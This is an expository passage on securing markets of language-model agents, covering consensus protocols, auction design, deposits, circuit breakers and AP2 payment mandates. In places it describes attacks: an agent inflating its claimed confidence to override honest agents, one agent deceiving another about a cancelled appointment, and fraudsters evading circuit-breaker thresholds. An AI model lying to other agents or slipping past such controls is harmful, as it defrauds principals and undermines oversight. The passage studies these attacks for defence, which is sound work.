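Castro and Liskov's replicas must be deterministic, meaning the same request in the same state always produces the same result. Language models may give different answers to the same question, and people who consult several usually want the correct answer, not just one the models agree on. Some newer protocols therefore use the models' own judgements about which answers are correct.

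Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, proposed an agreement protocol called CP-WBFT, which weights answers by confidence. Each agent answers a question, and a probe assigns the answer a confidence between 0 and 1. An agent then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour is more confident. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and uses the number of supporters only to break ties.

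In the main experiment, six of the seven agents were Byzantine, whereas the classical bound allows only two. Zheng and colleagues tried two probes on arithmetic questions and on questions that test whether a model recognises unsafe requests. One probe prompts the agent to state its confidence. With all agents connected, this probe raised the share of agents with the right answer from 70% to 90% in arithmetic, but only from 25.7% to 30% on the safety questions. The other probe, which reads the model's internal activations, raised the share from 14.3% to 100% on both.

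These results do not contradict the one-third bound, because the "Byzantine" agents were weaker models that did not try to deceive anyone. In the experiments with the first probe, the Byzantine agents were GPT-3.5-turbo and the honest one was GPT-4o-mini. In those with the second, the Byzantine agents were Llama 3 and the honest one was Llama 3.1, each with 8 billion parameters. All seven agents followed the procedure, so they were honest by the usual definition, although six of them were often mistaken.

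The task was also easier because the researchers picked ten questions per subject that separated strong models from weak ones. The starting figure of 14.3% is one in seven, so in those runs the strong agent was always right and the weak ones always wrong. The group only had to identify the better model, which is possible with a good enough probe no matter how many weak models there are. The classical bound applies when members have no outside evidence about who is right and the traitors may send any messages they like.

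The more successful probe also needs access to the model's activations, which a stranger is unlikely to give. It averages the activations across the answer, compresses them to 256 numbers and feeds these to a classifier trained on answers labelled right or wrong. For the layers Zheng and colleagues chose, the classifier was correct about 85% of the time on arithmetic and 93–95% of the time on the safety questions. A2A hides a counterparty's model, so a seller's agent would have to run the probe itself and report the result, which it could falsify. The simpler probe is even easier to cheat, since the agent only has to write "1.0".

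Under these rules, one agent that lies about its confidence can override six honest agents, even though the protocol coped with six weak models out of seven. Suppose six honest agents answer 35 with a confidence of 0.9, and a hostile agent answers 40 with a claimed confidence of 1.0. If all six are connected to the hostile agent, they all switch to 40. Even if none of them switched, 40 would win the final count by 1.0 to 0.9.

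Another way to tolerate more traitors is to require less agreement. *IBGP* (Mao, Kang and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks that need only k participants, for example if the seller gave its discount to any three firms. Either at least k of the honest members who want to act must do so, or none of them may. In each round before the last, a member stays in only if it hears from at least k + t willing members, where t is the number of attackers. In the last round, it needs to hear from only k.

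A shared random process picks the final round, which stays secret until it arrives, so attackers have to guess when a lie would split the group. The protocol scored above 96% for robustness in seven of eight simulated game settings, but only 51.5% in the eighth. Mao and colleagues say it can tolerate a larger share of attackers than classical protocols, although attackers made up at most a quarter of the participants in these tests.

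### Self-Anchored Consensus

*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested CP-WBFT against agents that claim a confidence of 1.0. The paper, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, also proposed an alternative called Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), in which each agent judges the others' answers itself and ignores their claimed confidence.

An agent answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. It sends the answer to its neighbours and receives theirs. Its model then works through the problem again and scores each neighbour's answer. The agent discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers, but only those that score below its own. It shows the rest to its model, which may keep or revise the agent's answer. With seven agents and the six rounds used in the experiments, this takes 7 × (1 + 2 × 6) = 91 model calls per question.

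Lee and colleagues assume that each reliable agent has at most F unreliable neighbours, whether hostile or mistaken, and require the network to be (F + 1)-robust. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents within it, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. Even if every agent in an (F + 1)-robust network ignores up to F neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others, so filtering cannot split the network into isolated groups. Seven agents that are all connected to one another form a 4-robust network, so F can be as high as 3.

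This is more than the two traitors the classical bound would allow, but SAC guarantees less. An answer that survives a reliable agent's filter scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from any reliable agent. A language model assigns the scores, so a surviving answer may still be wrong, and honest agents may finish with different answers.

The table compares the two protocols on mathematics problems, using networks of seven agents all connected to one another. It shows how often the honest agents' majority answer was correct, and how SAC changed the accuracy of the stronger honest agents.

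| Problems | Hostile agents | CP-WBFT | SAC | Stronger agents before and after SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 problems from MATH | 1 | 49.0% | 78.0% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | 1 | 47.2% | 74.6% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | 1 | 0.0% | 76.7% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | 3 | 10.0% | 93.3% | 100% → 93% |

The results confirm that CP-WBFT fails badly when an agent lies about its confidence. They are weaker evidence that SAC can withstand a determined attacker, because the false confidence scores have no effect on SAC. The hostile agents' answers came from a weak model responding to unrelated questions, so they should have been easy to reject. A plausible answer with one well-hidden mistake would be a harder test.

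SAC also did more to contain damage than to improve the best agents. On HMMT-25, a set of competition problems, the four honest agents ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol and answered every problem correctly before they saw anyone else's answer. A simple majority vote at that point would have scored 100%, but six rounds of SAC lowered the score to 93.3%. Weaker agents gained more, with their accuracy on MATH-500 rising from 42% to 55%.

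The method works best when an agent can check an answer by solving the problem itself. Even then, an overconfident agent may reject correct answers and remain wrong, as Lee and colleagues point out.

### Agreement on a false answer

Classical agreement protocols get honest members to agree on a statement without trying to establish whether it is true. Lamport and colleagues note that a faulty input device may supply meaningless values, and that their solution ensures only that all honest processors use the same values. In Castro and Liskov's file system, a user with write permission can fill a shared file with garbage, and every honest replica will store it.

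The buying group could therefore agree unanimously on an order with a fraudulent seller, even if no member is Byzantine. If the seller tells all four agents that it has 2,000 seals in stock, they can agree that it made the claim even if the warehouse is empty. Separate sources of information, such as a courier's record or an earlier customer's report, would help only if the seller does not control them too.

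Agreement is more useful when the group can answer the question from its own records. For example, four trade associations could jointly keep a marketplace's list of suspended sellers. If each ran one machine, a single corrupt association could not secretly reinstate a fraudster or show different lists to different buyers. The associations would still need some other way to find out who deserved suspension. SAGA-BFT is also best used for questions of record, such as whether an owner has revoked an agent's access.

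### Assumptions behind the guarantees

The classical guarantees depend on several assumptions that are easier to satisfy in a data centre than among strangers' agents:

- Members know who belongs to the group and can tell who sent each message. Castro and Liskov's replicas have one another's public keys from the start.
- No more than f members are Byzantine. Two quorums may share only f + 1 members, so with one extra traitor the whole overlap could be dishonest and two conflicting decisions could both win.
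- Honest members follow the protocol exactly. They count votes correctly and never vote twice on the same question. A language model might skip a step or let another agent talk it out of one, so it is safer to have ordinary software count the votes and use the model only to form an opinion.
- Failures are independent. Castro and Liskov recommend that each replica have its own implementation, operating system, password and administrator. Four agents that run the same model might all fall for the same trick.
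- Attackers cannot forge signatures, where the protocol uses them, and messages arrive soon enough for the group to make progress.

In an open system, an attacker can exceed the limit on traitors by adding members. If the four firms in the buying group are all honest, they could admit one traitor and still be safe. But if a fraudster registered two agents, the group would have six members, and it needs seven to tolerate two traitors. Some consensus protocols work without a membership list, but they need another way to limit the influence one attacker can gain by creating identities.

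## The case for making honesty the most profitable choice

An agreement protocol can still work when a few members break its rules, but in a market nearly every participant may have a reason to break them. A seller earns more by exaggerating scarcity, and a buyer pays less by hiding how badly it needs the goods. Economists who study mechanism design therefore assume that participants act in their own interest, and choose rules under which each one earns the most by being honest.

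A mechanism is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is each participant's best choice. In the strongest form, honesty is best whatever the others report, so an agent doesn't have to predict what its rivals will do. Such a mechanism can work with any number of self-interested agents, even if all of them would cheat if it benefited them. It relies on agents recognising and pursuing their own advantage, which language models may not always do.

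### Truthful bidding in a second-price auction

Suppose a dealer invites purchasing agents to send sealed bids for a leftover batch of seals, which is worth $5,000 to the pump firm. If the winner pays its own bid, the firm's agent gains nothing by winning at $5,000, so it will bid less. How much less depends on its guesses about the other bidders. *Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) describes the standard case, in which two self-interested bidders have values equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and each bids half of what the item is worth to it.

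In a second-price auction, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. The pump firm's agent should then bid exactly $5,000. To see why, let p be the highest bid from anyone else.

- If p is below $5,000, a truthful bid wins and the firm gains $5,000 − p. Any other winning bid leads to the same price, and a losing bid gives up the profit.
- If p is above $5,000, a truthful bid loses and the firm gains nothing. To win, its agent would have to bid more than p, and the firm would pay more than the batch is worth to it.

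If p is exactly $5,000, the firm gains nothing whether it wins or loses. So no bid ever does better than the truthful one, and the agent can work this out without knowing p. The firm's bid affects whether it wins, but the price it pays depends on another bidder's bid.

The auction also works in reverse. The pump firm could ask sellers for sealed quotes, buy from the one with the lowest quote and pay it the second-lowest quote. If two sellers have costs of $4,000 and $4,600, each does best by quoting its cost. The first then wins and receives $4,600.

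But a fraudster who never intends to ship has almost no costs, so it can truthfully quote close to zero, beat both sellers, and collect $4,000. The auction gives sellers a reason to be honest about their costs but no reason to deliver, so the firm needs some other arrangement for that, such as holding back payment until the seals arrive or requiring a deposit.

### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment rule

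The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism extends the second-price idea to several items that bidders may want in combination. Each bidder reports what every combination is worth to it, and the auctioneer picks the allocation with the highest total reported value. Each bidder then pays for the loss that its presence causes the others:

payment = (highest total value the others could get if this bidder were absent) − (total value the others get in the chosen allocation)

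Suppose the dealer sells item A, a batch of seals, and item B, the metal sleeves that fit them. One bidder offers $7,000 for A, another offers $12,000 for the pair, and a third offers $7,000 for B. The first and third bidders win because their bids total $14,000, which is more than $12,000. Without the first bidder, the pair would go to the second bidder, and the total value to the other bidders would be $12,000. With the first bidder, that total is only $7,000, so the first bidder pays the difference of $5,000. The third bidder pays $5,000 for the same reason. When there is only one item, the rule reduces to the second-price auction.

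Honesty is again the best choice. A bidder's gain is the true value of what it receives, plus the total value the others get, minus what the others could have got without it. The bidder's report cannot change the last amount, so the bidder wants the sum of the first two to be as large as possible. The auctioneer maximises the total of all reported values, which equals that sum when the bidder reports truthfully. A false report can change the allocation, but not to one that is better for the bidder.

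### One bidder under two names

The VCG rule charges each bidder for the harm it does to the other bidders, so the auctioneer has to know which bidders are separate. *The effect of false-name bids in combinatorial auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2004) showed that one bidder can profit by posing as several. In one of its examples, a bidder values each of two items at 7, and a rival offers 12 for the pair. If the first bidder uses its own name, it wins both items and pays 12. If it splits its bid between two names, it recreates the three-bidder auction above and pays 5 + 5 = 10.

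The saving can be much larger. Suppose a shipyard needs both the seals and the sleeves and honestly offers 8 for the pair. An attacker bids 9 for the seals under one name and 9 for the sleeves under another. The attacker wins both items because the two bids total 18, which is more than the shipyard's 8.

| Name | Others' best total without this name | Others' total in the actual result | Payment |
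|---|---|---|---|
| First name, wins A | 9, with B going to the second name | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |
| Second name, wins B | 9, with A going to the first name | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 |

If the auctioneer removes either name from the calculation, the other still outbids the shipyard, so neither appears to have harmed the shipyard. If the attacker had bid 18 for the pair under one name, removing that bid would have let the shipyard win, so the attacker would have paid 8.

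Even an attacker that values the pair at only 1 gains 1, while the shipyard goes without goods worth 8. But an unexpected rival can make the bluff expensive. If another firm offers 8.5 for A alone, the first name's payment rises to (8.5 + 9) − 9 = 8.5. The attack is therefore safest when the attacker has a good idea of who else is bidding.

A cleverer payment rule can't fully solve the problem. Yokoo and colleagues proved that no auction for combinations of items can both make false names pointless and always give the items to those who value them most. Their argument supposes that such an auction exists and derives a contradiction, which is easier to follow with numbers:

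1. Take the earlier auction with bids of 7 for A, 12 for the pair and 7 for B. The bidder for A would still win with a bid of 5.1, since 5.1 + 7 is more than 12. At that bid it would pay at most 5.1, because otherwise someone who really valued A at 5.1 would lose money by being honest. So a bid of 7 must not cost more than 5.1 either, or the bidder would understate its value. The same limit applies to the bidder for B.
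2. Now replace those two bidders with one that values each item at 7. It could pose as both of them, so the auction must not charge it more than 10.2 for the pair.
3. Finally, take a bidder that values each item at 5.5, or 11 for the pair. The items should go to the rival who offers 12. But if the bidder claims to value each item at 7, it gets the pair for at most 10.2 and gains at least 0.8. It does better by lying.

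An auctioneer must therefore give something up. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (2000), an earlier paper by the same researchers, proposed an auction called LDS that keeps honesty profitable even when bidders can use false names. LDS does not always give the items to the bidders who value them most, though in simulations it did better than selling everything as one bundle.

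Some auctions are safe from false names without any repair. According to Yokoo and colleagues, bidders gain nothing by using false names under VCG if new bidders never add more value to a large auction than they would to a smaller one. Auctions of identical items meet this condition if each extra item is worth no more to a bidder than the last. The attack on the shipyard worked because the shipyard needed A and B together. Even with identical seals, the condition may fail if the pump firm, which needs 400, values 200 at less than half as much as 400.

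### Bidders who want a rival to lose

In a second-price auction, a losing bidder can set the winner's price without paying anything itself. A bidder interested only in its own profit has no reason to use this power, but a competitor might. *Spiteful Bidding in Sealed-Bid Auctions* (Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham, 2005) analyses bidders who want both to increase their own profit and to reduce their rivals'. This can be rational, since in a closed market a competitor's loss today may become one's own gain later. The proof that truthful bidding is the best strategy assumes that bidders care only about what they gain from the auction itself, so it does not cover this case.

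Sharma and Sandholm give an example of an auction in which the winner pays the losing bid. The item is worth 5 to one bidder and 10 to another, and each counts a tenth of the other's gain as its own loss. If both bid truthfully, the second bidder wins, pays 5 and gains 5, so the first loses 0.5. If the first bids 8 instead, the second pays 8 and gains only 2, which cuts the first bidder's loss to 0.2. The first bidder pays nothing in either case. But if it had overestimated its rival, and the rival had bid only 7, the first bidder would have won and had to pay 7 for an item worth 5 to it.

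With α as the weight on a rival's gain, and values equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v bids

b(v) = ((1 + α)v + α) / (1 + 2α)

when everyone is equally spiteful. If α = 0, this gives the truthful bid v. If α = 1, a bidder with a value of 0.5 bids about 0.67, and one with no use for the item bids a third of the maximum. Brandt and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the number of bidders makes no difference to these bids. They also found that even slight spite makes second-price auctions more lucrative for the seller than first-price ones, as long as bidders still care about their own profit. A dealer might therefore have little reason to discourage it.

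When all bidders are equally spiteful, the item still goes to the one who values it most, but this can fail when one bidder is more spiteful than another. Suppose values run up to $10,000, and a spiteful competitor with α = 0.9 bids against a pump firm with no spite. Under the formulas Sharma and Sandholm derived for two bidders, the firm bids truthfully, while a competitor that values the batch at $3,000 bids about $6,300. If the batch is worth $6,000 to the firm, the competitor wins and loses $3,000. A hostile competitor might accept that loss to keep the firm's pumps idle.

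Designers can take spite into account. Tang and Sandholm (2012), in *Optimal Auctions for Spiteful Bidders*, derived an auction that sometimes pays the losers. In an open system, however, these payments could attract bidders who register under many names to collect them.

### Collusion and dishonest auctioneers

The proof that bidders do best by bidding truthfully covers only bidders acting alone, and two bidders acting together can often do better. In a second-price auction, the two highest bidders could agree that one will stay out. The other then wins at the third-highest bid, and they can share the saving.

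Yokoo and colleagues give an example of a VCG auction in which bidders can gain by colluding but not by using false names. Two bidders compete for two items. Each values its favourite at 10, the other item at 9 and the pair at 18. If they are honest, each wins its favourite and pays what the other loses as a result, 18 − 10 = 8, for a gain of 2. If they collude and each claims to have no use for the other's favourite, neither appears to deprive the other of anything, so both pay 0 and gain 10.

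An auction can also resist collusion but not false names. Suppose the dealer sets a fixed price and draws the winner at random from everyone willing to pay it. Colluders cannot lower the price, but a bidder with fifty names gets fifty chances to win.

The auctioneer may cheat too. Porter and Shoham, in *On Cheating in Sealed-Bid Auctions*, consider a seller who looks at the sealed bids in a second-price auction and adds a fake one to raise the price the winner pays. If the pump firm bids $5,000 and the next bid is $3,500, the dealer can invent a bid of $4,900 and collect an extra $1,400. A bidder who suspects this has a reason to bid less than its true value, so truthful bidding depends on trust in the auctioneer.

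### Self-interested and Byzantine members together

Mechanism design applies when all participants are self-interested, and fault-tolerant agreement applies when most are honest. An open market is likely to contain self-interested agents, a few broken or hostile ones, and perhaps some that follow the rules even when doing so is against their interest. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, proposed a model with all three types, called rational, Byzantine and altruistic.

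The classical theory counts every rational member that cheats as faulty. If cheating is profitable, all of them may cheat, which makes the theory's one-third limit on faulty members useless. A purely economic model is also insufficient, because even one broken member may behave in ways that no incentive explains.

The model has two standards for a protocol. The stricter one requires that the protocol keep its safety and liveness guarantees and that every rational member do best by following it exactly. The looser one allows rational members to take profitable shortcuts, as long as the guarantees hold no matter which shortcuts they take.

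Aiyer and colleagues built a backup service that meets the looser standard. Its members store copies of one another's files, so each has an incentive to delete other members' files to save space while relying on them to keep its own. Some cheating can be proved. For example, if a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two signed messages show that it broke its promise.

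Failure to send a message is harder to punish, because nobody else can tell whether the accused member stayed silent or the accuser is lying. The designers therefore had members refuse service to anyone who fails to send them an expected message, and give extra work to anyone whose message arrives late. Where the protocol allows a choice between two messages, the designers made both take the same amount of work to send, so that nobody saves effort by picking the less helpful one.

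The guarantees hold with any number of rational members, as long as at most (n − 2)/3 of the n members are Byzantine. Tolerating one Byzantine member therefore requires five members, compared with four in the classical theory. The prototype could back up 100 MB to ten machines in under four minutes and recover the data even if three of them failed.

The designer of such a protocol must know what rational members count as gains and losses, because a punishment works only if it outweighs the gain from cheating. Members must expect a long-term benefit from taking part. They must also assume that the maximum number of Byzantine members is present and will do them as much harm as possible. Rational members must not collude, and any that do count as Byzantine.

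A trusted authority also controls who may join and gives each member a single identity. Aiyer and colleagues had in mind groups like 500 students in a dormitory, and say they do not target systems with open membership. An agent with goals the designer did not foresee counts as Byzantine even if it is perfectly rational, so the spiteful competitor would count toward the one-third limit.

### Colluders and unpredictable players

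*Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory* (Abraham, Dolev and colleagues, 2006) deals with collusion. It starts from the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, a talk on the same research, gives a simple example of how two players can still gain together. Everyone chooses 0 or 1, and if all choose 0, each receives 1. If exactly two choose 1, those two receive 2 and the rest receive nothing. In all other cases, nobody receives anything. Everyone choosing 0 is a Nash equilibrium, since a player who switches alone loses its payoff, but any two players can gain by switching together.

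Abraham and colleagues define two stronger properties and then combine them:

- A set of strategies is k-resilient if no member of a coalition of up to k players can gain when the coalition departs from it. A Nash equilibrium is 1-resilient.
- It is t-immune if up to t players, whatever they do, cannot make any of the others worse off.
- It is (k, t)-robust if no coalition of up to k players can gain by departing from it, whatever up to t other players do.

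Truthful bidding in a second-price auction is 1-resilient. It isn't 2-resilient, because two bidders can gain by colluding. It isn't 1-immune either, because a single spiteful bidder can raise the winner's price.

The main theorem gives conditions under which players can replace a trusted mediator, such as an honest auctioneer, with messages among themselves. If a game has a (k, t)-robust solution with a mediator, the players can achieve the same solution without one, provided the group is large enough. The table shows how large the number of players, n, must be under different additional assumptions.

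| Condition | Smallest group for two colluders and one arbitrary player | Must the designer know the players' payoffs? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| n > 3(k + t) | 10 | No | None |
| n > 3t + 2k | 8 | Yes | A way to punish |
| n > 2(k + t) | 7 | Yes | Cryptography |
| n > 2t + k | 5 | Yes | Cryptography and a way to punish |

A punishment is a response that leaves colluders worse off than if they had cooperated, such as refusing to continue. In the versions that use cryptography, a coalition may still make a small gain, but the designer can make it as small as desired. With no colluders, the first condition becomes n > 3t, the classical bound for Byzantine agreement without signatures.

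Secret sharing shows why payoffs matter. Suppose five firms want to learn the median price they pay for seals without revealing their own prices, and all would report honestly to a trusted mediator. A cryptographic procedure can give each firm one share of the answer, and nobody can read the answer without all five shares. But a firm that prefers to be the only one to know could collect the other four shares and withhold its own.

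Abraham and colleagues prevent this by having the firms exchange shares over several rounds. In each round, the shares contain the real answer with probability α and a dummy otherwise, and nobody can tell which until they have exchanged them. If a firm withholds its share, everyone stops. Suppose learning the answer together is worth 10 to each firm, learning it alone is worth 40, and nobody gains anything if the exchange ends early. A firm that withholds its share gets 40α on average, while one that cooperates eventually gets 10. Cooperation is therefore at least as good when α ≤ 1/4, and with α = 1/4 the exchange takes four rounds on average. If the designer underestimates the value of sole knowledge and sets α at 1/2, a firm that withholds gets 20 on average, so the exchange breaks down.

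If few enough firms could collude, the group could avoid this dependence by splitting the answer into shares so that the other firms could recover it without the colluders' shares. This is why the designer does not need to know anyone's payoffs for the result in the first row of the table. That result still requires limits on the number of colluders and the number of players who behave arbitrarily, and one person running many agents could exceed either limit. All the results also assume a synchronous network, in which the players move in step and can tell when a message is missing.

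The theorem can remove the need to trust an auctioneer who might plant fake bids, but it cannot fix weaknesses in the auction itself. If two bidders could profit by colluding under an honest auctioneer, they still can when a cryptographic procedure replaces the auctioneer.

### The price of malice

If no rules can keep every hostile agent out, a designer may want to know how much damage those that get in can do. *When Selfish Meets Evil* (Moscibroda, Schmid and Wattenhofer, 2006) introduced a measure of this damage called the price of malice. It builds on the older price of anarchy, which is the total cost in the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the lowest total cost possible with full cooperation. A price of anarchy of 3 means that selfishness can triple the total cost.

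The new measure requires a different equilibrium, because selfish players may not know that hostile ones are present. In a Byzantine Nash equilibrium, no selfish player can reduce the cost it expects, given what it knows. With b hostile players, the price of malice is

PoM(b) = (worst-case cost ratio with b hostile players) / (price of anarchy)

The total cost includes only the selfish players' costs. If it also included the hostile players' costs, they could raise the total by harming themselves, as Dabrowski (2006) points out in *A Review of The Price of Malice and the Price of Anarchy*.

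Moscibroda and colleagues applied the measure to a game in which n computers form a grid and each owner decides whether to install antivirus software. Installing it costs 1, and an infection costs L. A virus starts at a random computer and spreads to every unprotected computer it can reach through other unprotected ones. An owner in an unprotected cluster of k computers therefore expects to lose L × k/n, and will install the software if this is more than 1. With 100 computers and L = 10, owners will go without the software in clusters of up to ten computers.

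Hostile players claim to have installed the software when they have not. Suppose one of them sits between two clusters of ten. The owners on each side believe that player blocks the virus, so each expects a loss of 10 × 10/100 = 1. But the two clusters and the hostile player form a single group of 21, so each owner's expected loss is actually 2.1.

If the selfish players don't know about the hostile ones, and b is less than about half of L, the price of malice grows in proportion to 1 + b²/L + b³/(sL), where s is the number of selfish players. Dabrowski reports that if the selfish players know how many hostile ones there are, but not where, and prepare for the worst case, the price of malice can fall below 1, meaning that the selfish players may be better off with some hostile ones around. Selfish owners normally install too little protection because they ignore the benefit to their neighbours,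 and fear can push them to install more. Moscibroda and colleagues call this improvement the fear factor and show that it is at most 48/√π, or about 27 times, in this game.

These results depend on a full description of the game, including every player's costs and connections, and on assumptions about what selfish players know and how they respond to risk. Dabrowski also notes that the results cover only one game. *Malicious Bayesian Congestion Games* (2008) extended the measure to games in which players share congested resources and each player has a known probability of being malicious. In a market that any agent can enter, nobody is likely to know that probability.

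In *On the Impact of Malicious Players in Distributed Systems* (2007), Schmid suggests using the price of anarchy and the price of malice to choose a defence. He suggests incentives, such as taxes on selfish behaviour, when the price of anarchy is high, and protection against hostile players, such as a login, when the price of malice is high.

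## The case for markets built to withstand attack

Auctions and agreement protocols lose their guarantees when too many participants are hostile, and nobody knows how many are hostile in a market that anyone can enter. Some designers therefore assume that a few attacks will succeed. They try to limit the victim's loss and, where possible, make the attacker pay for it. Most of their tools come from commerce and finance.

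### Escrow and deposits

In the earlier example, a payment service holds the pump firm's money in escrow until a courier confirms delivery. This also protects an honest seller, because the buyer has already handed over the money and can't take the seals without paying. The agreement needs a deadline, or a hostile seller could accept the order and leave the firm's money locked up indefinitely. If the seller doesn't deliver by the deadline, the firm gets its money back, but its pumps still stand idle.

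In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest covering quality as well as delivery by linking payment to the verdict of an "AI judge" that compares the result with the contract's terms. A smart contract, a program that carries out an agreement automatically, would then release or withhold the money. They warn that a party might manipulate the judge, and want independent bodies to supply judges and test them strictly. A judge assessing seals would also depend on whatever photographs and measurements the parties sent it.

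Tomašev and colleagues would require a deposit of the seller's own money before an agent accepts a high-consequence task. If an independent AI overseer found that the agent had acted maliciously or negligently, the deposit would go to the injured party or an insurance pool.

Suppose a seller gains G from a fraud that goes unnoticed. The market catches the fraud with probability p, and the seller then loses both the gain and the deposit D. Its average profit from cheating is

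(1 − p)G − pD

so cheating does not pay if D ≥ G(1 − p)/p. With G = $100 and p = 0.2, the deposit must be at least $400. The seller then has four chances in five of gaining $100 and one in five of losing $400, which average out to zero. If the market catches only one fraud in a hundred, the deposit rises to $9,900, and it may be cheaper to improve detection.

Honest sellers bear some of the cost. They have to lock up $400 to handle a $100 order, and they can lose it through an overseer's mistake. If overseers wrongly confiscate the deposit on 2% of honest orders, honest sellers lose an average of $8 an order, which could exceed their profit. Paying confiscated deposits to buyers also gives dishonest buyers a reason to complain about good seals.

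The formula does not cover the hostile competitor, which may accept the loss of $400. The deposit can still compensate the firm, but if the idle pumps cost the firm $2,000, it recovers only a fifth of that.

### One deposit behind several deals

A deposit large enough for one order may be too small for several. Suppose the seller uses the same $400 deposit to back five simultaneous $100 orders and cheats on all of them. Its average profit depends on how the market detects fraud and how much the market can take back.

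| Detection and penalty | Average profit from five frauds |
|---|---|
| One investigation has a 20% chance of exposing all five | 0.8 × $500 − 0.2 × $400 = $320 |
| Five independent checks, and the seller loses the deposit and the gains from the frauds detected | 5 × $80 − 0.672 × $400 ≈ $131 |
| Five independent checks, and one detection costs the seller the deposit and all five gains | 0.328 × $500 − 0.672 × $400 ≈ −$105 |

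The figure 0.672 is 1 − 0.8⁵, the chance that at least one of the five checks succeeds. If a single investigation exposes everything or nothing, the market needs a $2,000 deposit, or $400 per order. A deposit of $400 would be enough if the market took back all five gains after one detection, but it would have to hold every payment until it had finished all the checks.

The simplest remedy is to reserve a separate $400 for each open order. This requires either someone to track all the seller's orders or a shared record of them. Otherwise, the seller could show the same deposit to buyers on five unconnected marketplaces, and each order would look fully backed.

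### Batch clearing, cooling-off periods and circuit breakers

Fast agents can profit at the expense of slow ones without breaking any rule. Suppose a dealer offers 400 seals at $12 each, and news of a factory fire raises their value to $15. The fastest agent can buy them all before the dealer reacts and resell them for a profit of $1,200.

Batch clearing removes most of this advantage. The market collects orders for, say, a minute and then executes them together at a single price. The dealer has time to change its offer, and even if it doesn't, competing buyers push the price towards $15. An agent gains nothing by arriving first within a batch, so a buying agent that tends to accept the first quote is also safer. Speed still matters just before a batch closes. If the fast agent reacts a tenth of a second sooner than the dealer, it can exploit about one news item in 600. Batching does not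 stop bidders from colluding, and an operator who reads the orders before the close can trade on them.

A cooling-off period lets a party cancel a deal for a limited time after agreeing to it. It protects principals from their own agents' mistakes and from counterparties who exploit an agent's gullibility. Chugh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness*, had one agent falsely tell another that an appointment in its calendar had been cancelled. When all the agents ran GPT-5.4, the lie worked every time. In some runs, the deceived agent acted on the claim even though it recognised that nobody had verified it.

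A purchasing agent that believed a false claim about scarcity could commit the firm's budget in seconds. A day's delay would give staff a chance to notice, but only if someone reviews the order. A self-interested buyer could also exploit the delay by ordering at $12 and cancelling if the price falls overnight. A cancellation fee would discourage this, though buyers who cancel for good reasons would have to pay it too.

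A circuit breaker slows or stops trading when activity crosses a threshold, which limits how much an attacker can take before someone investigates. Tomašev and colleagues propose several levels of response. The market might begin by charging particular agents higher fees or limiting how often they can send requests. In an emergency, it could pause all non-essential activity.

An attacker who knows a circuit breaker's threshold can stay below it. If a marketplace freezes a new seller's account at $2,000 of sales an hour, a fraudster can take $1,900 every hour, or $45,600 a day. Tomašev and colleagues expect this behaviour and recommend secret thresholds that change over time. But honest sellers then can't tell what might get their accounts frozen. A hostile agent could also trip a breaker deliberately to halt a rival's trade, so the market gains safety but loses some liveness, meaning its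 ability to keep operating.

Small charges can deter attacks that consist of many cheap actions. Tomašev and colleagues suggest taxing each interaction between agents, though they note drawbacks. At one cent per request, the pump firm would pay 20 cents to ask 20 sellers for quotes, while an agent that sent a million requests to probe its rivals would pay $10,000.

### What a signed payment mandate proves

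The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) applies the same approach to payments. AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* treats every language model and agent as a potential attacker because it assumes that preventing prompt injection is infeasible. Google announced the protocol in September 2025, and version 0.2 followed in April 2026. Google has since contributed it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops authentication standards.

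AP2 relies on mandates, signed records of what a user has authorised. In AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a Checkout Mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy certain items, and a Payment Mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. A user who is present approves the final order. Otherwise, the user approves "open" mandates that set limits, and the agent later signs "closed" mandates for a particular order. The pump firm's purchase could go as follows:

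1. The purchasing agent drafts open mandates for 400 seals, with a maximum price of $6,000 and an expiry date. The firm could also list permitted sellers, but only those it already knows.
2. A manager approves the mandates on a Trusted Surface, a screen that no language model controls. The mandates include the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use them.
3. The seller signs a checkout with the items and the price. The agent puts a hash of it, a short digital fingerprint, into both closed mandates and signs them.
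4. The seller checks the Checkout Mandate, and a credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the Payment Mandate. If the signatures, fingerprint and limits are all in order, the payment goes ahead and the parties receive signed receipts.

These checks stop some attacks but not others.

| Attempt | Result |
|---|---|
| The seller changes the price after the agent signs | The fingerprint no longer matches |
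| The agent tries to spend $7,000 | The order exceeds the limit |
| A thief copies the open mandates | The thief lacks the agent's private key |
| The agent pays $5,900 for worthless seals | Every check succeeds |
| A hijacked agent uses one open mandate for two $5,900 orders | The buyer's software must prevent this; payment companies may refuse the second order but do not have to |

According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the limits keep the worst-case financial impact "strictly bounded" even when an agent chooses badly. The pump firm's loss is limited to $6,000 only if its agent can use the mandate just once. If the firm's software fails to enforce this and the payment companies do not object, the firm could lose $11,800. As with the deposit, someone has to track how often an agent uses the same authorisation.

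A mandate does not show whether the seller is reliable. AP2 makes the seller responsible for the accuracy of its stock and prices, so the seller's signature proves only that it made the offer. The mandates and receipts can serve as evidence of what each party agreed to, but AP2 does not specify how to resolve a dispute. The firm still needs escrow or a deposit to protect it from a seller who never ships.

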